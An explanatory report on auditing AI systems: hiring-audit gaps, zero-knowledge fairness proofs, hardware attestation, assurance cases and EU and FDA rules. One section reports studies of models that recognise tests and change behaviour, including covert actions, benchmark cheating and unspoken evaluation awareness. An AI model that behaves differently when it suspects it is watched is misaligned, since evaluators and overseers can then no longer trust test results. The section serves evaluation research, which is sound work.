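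Many tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, although employers set their own cutoffs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 16 of them are men, then 4% of the women and 16% of the men get interviews, and the ratio at the employer's cutoff is 0.25.

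Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference this could make. If s of a group's n known applicants were selected and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

Both figures assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower figure assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper figure assumes that it selected them all. In the example with 40 of 100 women selected, adding 20 applicants of unknown sex gives a selection rate for women between 40/120 and 60/120. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the impact ratio could be from 0.67 to 1.

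In the audits that disclosed how many applicants had unknown demographics, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The share falls to 28% if the unknown applicants are assumed to have the same demographic mix as the known ones. The second figure is more realistic, but people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who state it.

About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. Some of this data had little connection with the tool. In one case, the auditor generated the candidates' scores with a random number function, which would produce similar results for every group no matter how biased the tool was.

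The audits sometimes reveal disparities. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always in a comparison that involved race. Some of these low ratios may be due to chance, because an audit that compares many small groups is likely to find at least one. Auditors and vendors nevertheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, though the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

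### Is the audited system the one in use?

An audit describes the system the auditor examined, but the employer may since have updated the software, changed the cutoff or switched to another product with the same name. Gerchick and colleagues struggled to interpret changes between the 2023 and 2024 audits because the reports lacked version numbers or other details that would show whether the tool had changed. They recommend that future laws require version numbers in audits. They also recommend requiring that old audits stay available, since some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

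A version number helps only if the developer is honest about it, but a cryptographic commitment is harder to cheat. To make one, the developer runs the model's weights and a secret random number through a function that produces a short string of characters, then publishes the string. The string reveals nothing useful about the weights. Finding different weights that produce the same string is practically impossible, so the developer can't later pass off another model as the committed one.

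### Proving fairness without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about committed weights while keeping the weights secret. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer commits to the weights, and to a dataset if the statement involves one.
2. Both sides agree on an exact statement, such as "the model behind this commitment accepts two groups in the committed dataset at rates within 2 percentage points of each other".
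3. The developer's computer performs the calculation and produces a proof that every step was correct.
4. The verifier checks the proof against the published commitments and the statement. If the statement is false, the check fails except with negligible probability.

The verifier doesn't need to repeat the whole calculation. Much of a neural network's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. To check a claim that A × B = C, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

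A × (B × r) = C × r.

If C contains an error, a random r will almost always expose it. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, computing the product directly takes a billion individual multiplications, while the check takes three million. Zero-knowledge systems use similar tests on masked values, so the verifier learns whether the equation holds but not what the numbers are. Producing the proof still takes much more computation than running the model, especially for steps such as ReLU that aren't plain addition or multiplication.

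Outsiders normally need a model's weights to verify it formally. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by combining a zero-knowledge proof with an algorithm for certifying the fairness of fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Yadav and colleagues report that the system is practical to run.

The OATH system proves group fairness instead. It works with any classifier that outputs a score, if there is a way to prove the classifier's individual predictions. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes how the developer commits to a model and a calibration dataset, adjusts the model's decisions to satisfy a fairness measure on that dataset, and proves that the adjustment was correct. The developer then proves statistics about each group's outcomes. ZKAudit, also from 2024,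 extends the commitment to training, so a developer can prove that the weights came from a particular dataset without revealing either.

Proving predictions one at a time is expensive. *FairZK* (2025) avoids this by calculating fairness from the weights and summary information about the inputs, with no need to run the model on a dataset. A single linear layer, which multiplies its input by a table W, shows why this is possible. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average inputs of two groups, then

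distance between average outputs ≤ ‖W‖ × distance between μ₁ and μ₂,

where ‖W‖, the spectral norm, is the most that W can stretch any input. If W at most doubles distances and the groups' average inputs are 0.1 apart, their average outputs are at most 0.2 apart. The developer can prove the value of ‖W‖ without revealing W. Bounds like this multiply from layer to layer, so they can become very loose. Ten layers that each at most double distances could together stretch them 1,024 times.

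FairZK produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. That is fast enough for many classifiers used in lending or hiring, and a developer needs only one proof per version of the model. If the time grew in proportion to size, a proof for a language model a thousand times larger would take about four days, but memory could be a greater obstacle. It is also unclear what statement about a chatbot's weights would establish that its written answers are fair.

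### Attestation by hardware

Hardware attestation can show which model produced a result with less computation than a cryptographic proof. Some processors have a protected area that their owner can't inspect or alter while a program runs there. The manufacturer installs a secret key in each processor. When the protected area loads a program and a model, the processor computes a short fingerprint of both and signs it with the key. Anyone can check the signature using the manufacturer's public key.

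An auditor could run a fairness test this way and get a signed record of the test program, the model, the dataset and the result. The operator could also attach a signature to each decision in daily use, so that applicants could confirm that the audited model had judged their applications. The model runs at nearly normal speed because the chip performs the calculation once and doesn't have to prove each step.

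The drawback of attestation is that everyone has to trust the hardware. The manufacturer has to protect its keys, and the chip has to resist tampering, often while it sits in the building of the operator who might want to tamper with it. A zero-knowledge proof relies instead on mathematical assumptions that many researchers have tried to break. Attestation is probably good enough to detect careless version changes, but it protects less well against someone determined to cheat.

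### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose a bank proves that its model accepts men and women at rates within 2 percentage points of each other on a committed dataset. The verifier can be practically certain that the calculation is correct, but not that the dataset resembles the bank's applicants. The proof would still be valid if the bank had chosen 5,000 past applicants from one prosperous suburb, tried 50 datasets and committed to the one with the smallest gap, or mislabeled people's sex.

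Requiring the bank to commit to the weights before an independent party draws the test cases solves part of the problem. This order matters especially for OATH because its calibration dataset is also used to adjust the model's decisions, so a small gap on that data is partly a result of the adjustment. A fresh sample would give a less biased estimate of the gap, but the bank would still need a confidence interval because cryptography doesn't reduce sampling error.

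The proof also doesn't show that equal acceptance rates are the right criterion. Fairness measures conflict with one another, so a bank could choose whichever one its model passes. Freiberger and Buchmann (2024), in *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, interviewed 14 practitioners and researchers, nine of whom said that what counts as fair depends on the use. Freiberger and Buchmann also found no common standard for audits. Someone other than the developer therefore has to choose and justify the criterion before a proof about it is worth much.

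A proof about an audited model doesn't show that the bank uses that model. To show that, the bank would have to prove or attest each decision separately, including the cutoff and any manual overrides. The bank's applicants may also change after the proof.

### Models that recognize tests

A language model with the same weights can behave differently in a test if it detects details that suggest an evaluation, such as an implausible company or a temptation placed too conveniently. A commitment to the weights can't reveal this, because the weights haven't changed. In the hiring experiments by Vohra and Ravikiran, the models usually identified the purpose of the simplest comparisons and ranked the matching candidates as equal.

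The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to nearly matching US models within a few months.

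The 96% is not the share of episodes in which the model concluded that it was in a test, or in which it changed its behavior. What matters is whether suspicion is more common in tests than in use, and whether it affects what the model does. Let s be the share of test episodes in which a model suspects a test, and d the share of real uses in which it does. If it fails at rate f₁ when suspicious and f₀ otherwise, then

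failure rate in use − failure rate in tests = (s − d) × (f₀ − f₁).

If a model suspects a test in 96% of test episodes (s) and 10% of real uses (d), and fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test (f₁) and 10% of the time when it doesn't (f₀), it fails in 1.4% of test episodes and 9.1% of real uses. The values of d, f₁ and f₀ are invented. The gap would be zero if the model suspected a test equally often in both settings, or if it failed equally often whether or not it suspected one.

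When a model often suspects that it is being tested, evaluators also get little evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't. An evaluator who sees no failures in 1,000 episodes would normally put the failure rate below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If only 40 of those episodes were free of suspicion, the same calculation for those 40 gives an upper limit of about 7%. Even that limit may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The analysis found unwritten signs of test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written ones.

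Experiments have given different results on how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behavior. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to edit the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is direct evidence that the reasoning affected behavior, and the researchers could get it only because they could edit the model's reasoning.

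*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found instead that safety evaluations made models look less safe than they were. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in evaluations and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. A correct description of what the evaluation measured improved a model's results substantially, while a wrong one worsened them.

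This may also explain a result for a newer model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed that the task was a test but also hinted at what the test measured. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single environment.

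Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume that test recognition is always present and materially affects any result based on queries alone. That goes further than the evidence, given Hsu and Arnesen's findings, and Apollo would benefit from the deeper access it recommends. Still, an evaluator who can only query a model usually can't tell how large the effect is, or even whether it makes the model look better or worse. These experiments concerned safety and cheating, so they don't show how much test recognition distorts measurements of fairness.

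Making tests more realistic should help, and evaluators can check whether it has. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They looked for sabotage and also examined how readily the models distinguished evaluation from deployment, and how well they could do so. Evaluators can check more directly by comparing test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did and as OpenAI is starting to do regularly. An outside auditor could make the same comparison only if the operator shared those records, some of which would contain private conversations.

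## Assurance cases and legal requirements

Even an auditor with full access to a system ends up with separate pieces of evidence, such as a test result, a proof about the weights and several months of records. An assurance case is a written argument that connects them. It starts with a top claim, divides that claim into sub-claims that together imply it, gives evidence for each, and states the conditions under which the argument holds.

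Engineers wrote assurance cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft long before anyone wrote them for AI. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe two documents that apply the practice to self-driving vehicles. UL 4600 provides a structure for scrutinizing the evidence behind a safety claim, and ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on arguing that a vehicle's AI components are safe.

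### A case for a triage model

Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort emergency patients into those who need urgent care and those who can wait. A simple backup rule overrides the model when a patient's vital signs are dangerous. The top claim of the assurance case is that version 3 of this system classifies at most 1% of urgent patients as able to wait, among both women and men at this hospital.

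| Sub-claim | Evidence | Condition | After a move to a new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system missed at most 1% of urgent women and of urgent men in past admissions | Binomial bounds from a random sample of each group | Doctors later judged correctly who had been urgent | Still true of the first hospital |
| The backup rule sends every patient with dangerous vital signs straight to a doctor | Formal proof | Staff enter measurements in the expected units | Holds if the units are the same |
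| Future patients resemble past ones in the ways that affect errors | Steady results over three years | No new disease or change in who comes | **Fails: the evidence covers only the first hospital** |
| Nurses act on the system's warnings | Observation of shifts | Staffing stays the same | Needs a new check |

The third sub-claim links the test results to future patients. At a new hospital, patients may be older, arrive later or describe their symptoms in another language. The system might still work well there, but the old results are no longer evidence that it does. The new hospital can reuse the proof once it has checked the units, but it has to collect outcome data on its own patients.

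Doubts about sub-claims add up, so if each of the four has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

### Combining tests with earlier confidence

An assessor usually has some confidence in a system before testing it, perhaps from its design or from experience with similar products. Bayesian inference can combine this confidence with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Bishop, Strigini, Povyakalo and other researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial belief and then assumes the least favorable probabilities consistent with it. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) explains that the method was meant for safety-critical software that had run without failure. *Assessing Safety-Critical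 Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it to records that include a few failures.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before testing, that the triage system meets its developer's goal of missing at most 0.1% of urgent patients. The assessor has no view about the other 10%. The least favorable assumption puts the 90% at a miss rate of exactly 0.1% and the other 10% just above the claimed limit of 1%, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from a good one. If the system then handles n urgent patients without a miss, the confidence that its miss rate is at most 1% is

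0.9 × 0.999^n / (0.9 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × 0.99^n).

This reaches 95% after 83 patients. The ordinary binomial bound, which ignores earlier evidence, requires 299. But an assessor who starts with 50% confidence in the goal needs 326 patients, and one who starts with 10% needs 569. The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is already 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as they are, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence would need 476 million.

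The result therefore depends heavily on whether the assessor can defend the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety backups that engineers can verify, and on how often similar systems have been sound. The proof about the triage system's backup rule helps, but it does not cover urgent patients whose vital signs look normal. An assessor who chose 90% to shorten the test would be assuming much of the conclusion.

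If the assessor also assumes that no such system could have a miss rate below 0.01%, a single miss raises the requirement from 83 patients to 539. The increase is large because the least favorable assumption is now that a good system would almost never miss anyone, so the miss is strong evidence of a bad one.

The assessment also depends on how precisely the hospital records failures. Salako and Muhammad analyzed a monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. If the hospital records only that a failure occurred, enough further runs without failure restore the assessor's confidence. If it also records the type of failure, and the assessor can't set a minimum rate for each type, conservative confidence drops to zero after one failure and never recovers. Vaguer records can therefore make an assessment too optimistic, even if the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

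The least favorable assumption also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assumption that is cautious for one measure can be too optimistic for another. A hospital may care more about the chance of going the next year without a miss than about a bound on the miss rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case answers to questions of that kind.

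An assessor can also use the method to work out how much testing a new hospital needs, given the system's record at another. Suppose the system has missed none of 83 urgent patients at the first hospital. Under Zhao and colleagues' theorem for a change of environment, the new hospital needs no further testing if the assessor is certain that the system is at least as safe there, 24 patients without a miss if the assessor is 99% confident of this, and 91 if the assessor is 95% confident.

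The new hospital needs 91 patients, more than the 83 the first hospital needed, because the two beliefs together guarantee only 85% confidence that the system meets its goal there. Starting from 85% with no earlier record would take 134 patients, so the first hospital's record helps, but only up to a point. After 300 patients with no misses at the first hospital, the new one needs only 53, but after 1,000 it needs 112, because a perfect record that long begins to suggest that the first hospital's patients are unusually easy to sort.

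### Evidence that shares a flaw

A second test adds much less support when it can mislead for the same reason as the first. If each test has a 10% chance of being misleading and the two are independent, both mislead only 1% of the time. But if half of each test's risk comes from the same source, both mislead at least 5% of the time.

The triage system's developer might test it on past records and then in a live trial with different patients and staff. If both tests use the nurse's decision as the right answer, and nurses tend to overlook heart attacks with unusual symptoms, both will count the same mistakes as correct. Epic's figures for its first sepsis model had this kind of problem because Epic dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, and more studies using that definition would have had it too.

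Repeated runs of one test can also be less informative than they look. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when the results of runs may depend on one another, more runs without failure can eventually lower an assessor's conservative confidence. A very long series of successes may mean only that the runs resemble each other.

Nobody can prove that two pieces of evidence are fully independent. An assessor can look for assumptions that appear under more than one sub-claim, and count the doubt about each in full instead of shrinking it by multiplying probabilities as if the evidence were independent. Evidence from a different source helps more than another test of the same kind. For the triage system, an assessor could check which waiting patients were later admitted to intensive care.

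### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document much of what an assurance case would contain. These systems include those for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, and many AI components of regulated products such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 10* addresses distribution shift by requiring training and test data to be representative and to reflect the geographical, behavioral and other characteristics of the setting in which the system will operate. A developer that offers a triage model to every hospital in Europe therefore needs much broader data than one that limits the model's intended use to a single region.

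The duty on performance is vaguer. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, points out that the Act doesn't clearly define these terms. For systems that keep learning in use, the European Commission's *Article 15* also requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

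Developers must also monitor their systems after sale, under a written plan in the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans.

The main duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

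| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The law presumes that a system complies if it meets the standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. They published the first standard in October 2026, on quality management in companies that provide AI systems, and the rest are still in development. Developers therefore have a standard for how to organize their work, but none yet for how accurate a system or how representative its data must be.

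In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems. Someone worried about discrimination could instead object to the delay, because it leaves job applicants without these protections for longer.

The law exempts systems already on sale when the duties start until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers further copies of the same model. This fits poorly with the evidence on changing populations. Unless the 2030 deadline for public authorities applies, a developer could sell an old triage model to 50 new hospitals without complying, even though each sale would undermine the third sub-claim in the triage case.

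The Digital Omnibus also makes fairness testing easier. It allows deployers, not just developers of high-risk systems, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and other data won't do. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. This could reduce the kind of gaps in demographic data that weakened New York's hiring audits, but it doesn't require deployers to look for bias.

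### Changes approved in advance

Frequent retraining is awkward for regulators because the version they approved soon goes out of date. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

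The FDA might allow a triage developer to retrain its model every three months on recent patients, and to release the new version only if it misses at most 1% of women and at most 1% of men who need urgent care in a fresh test set. The developer's plan for these updates could not extend the system to children if the FDA had cleared it only for adults, since that would change its intended use. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning. They don't need a new assessment for changes that the developer specified at the first one.

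Both schemes cover changes the developer makes to the system. If a new disease changes the patient population but the model stays the same, the plan doesn't by itself trigger a new review, so the hospital has to rely on monitoring.

### General-purpose models

Unlike a triage model, a general-purpose language model has more uses than its developer can list, so the developer can't know which population the test data should represent. Raman, Shen and colleagues argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that fairness depends on the setting, and that researchers don't yet understand how a developer's choices affect fairness in later uses. They therefore oppose requiring every model to meet a fixed measure, such as each group's selection rate being at least 80% of the highest group's.

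One proposal would require AI providers and deployers to gather and share information. Providers, who make a model available to others, would disclose whom they supply and would support research into how development choices affect fairness. Deployers, who build the model into a product or use it in their own work, would share information about their users and test the system in its actual setting.

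This division makes sense because a hospital, unlike a model's maker, knows its patients. But a hospital usually can't inspect the weights or training data, so it may find a disparity without being able to explain or fix it. Raman and colleagues also accept that disclosure doesn't guarantee accountability.

Under the AI Act, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a triage tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties of that role. The Digital Omnibus requires the original maker to give that company technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The maker can avoid these obligations by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Many makers will probably do so, since it may take only a sentence in their terms of use.

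A separate rule still requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model for it, covering the information and access the provider needs. A small company may struggle to get good terms from a large supplier, but it should at least ask for notice of every model update.

As the deployer, the hospital must follow the provider's instructions, make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative, and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health or rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

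### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The main criticism of assurance cases is that they can become paperwork in support of a decision already made. The developer, which wants to sell the product, usually writes the case and chooses its sub-claims and evidence. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people involved in the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. They had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe and had treated the case as a box-ticking exercise.

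One remedy is to make the case include the evidence against it. Salako and Muhammad mention Assurance 2.0, an approach that explicitly addresses "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. For the triage system, these could include a poor result at another hospital or doubts about the nurses' judgments. The writers would have to answer each one or record it as a remaining doubt. They could still list only objections they can easily answer, so it is better if someone else writes the list.

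Independent review helps for the same reason, but it can also fail. Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case had not done its job properly. A reviewer needs access to the underlying data, enough time, and a contract that doesn't depend on approving the case.

An assurance case should also state in advance what would end the system's use. Alsayed argues in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) that oversight often stops at reporting a problem, and proposes fixed categories of readiness and escalation that determine what happens next. Alsayed is affiliated with an AI assurance firm and has an interest in such a product, but a preset rule still makes it harder to explain away bad results.

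The hospital could, for example, check urgent patients in separate batches of 100 consecutive patients and commit to suspending the triage system if it misses four or more in a batch. If the true miss rate is 1%, each batch has about a 2% chance of triggering a needless suspension. If the rate has risen to 5%, the chance of a suspension is about 74% per batch. The rule works only if the hospital learns which of the patients it told to wait were urgent, so the assurance case also has to name the person who follows them up.
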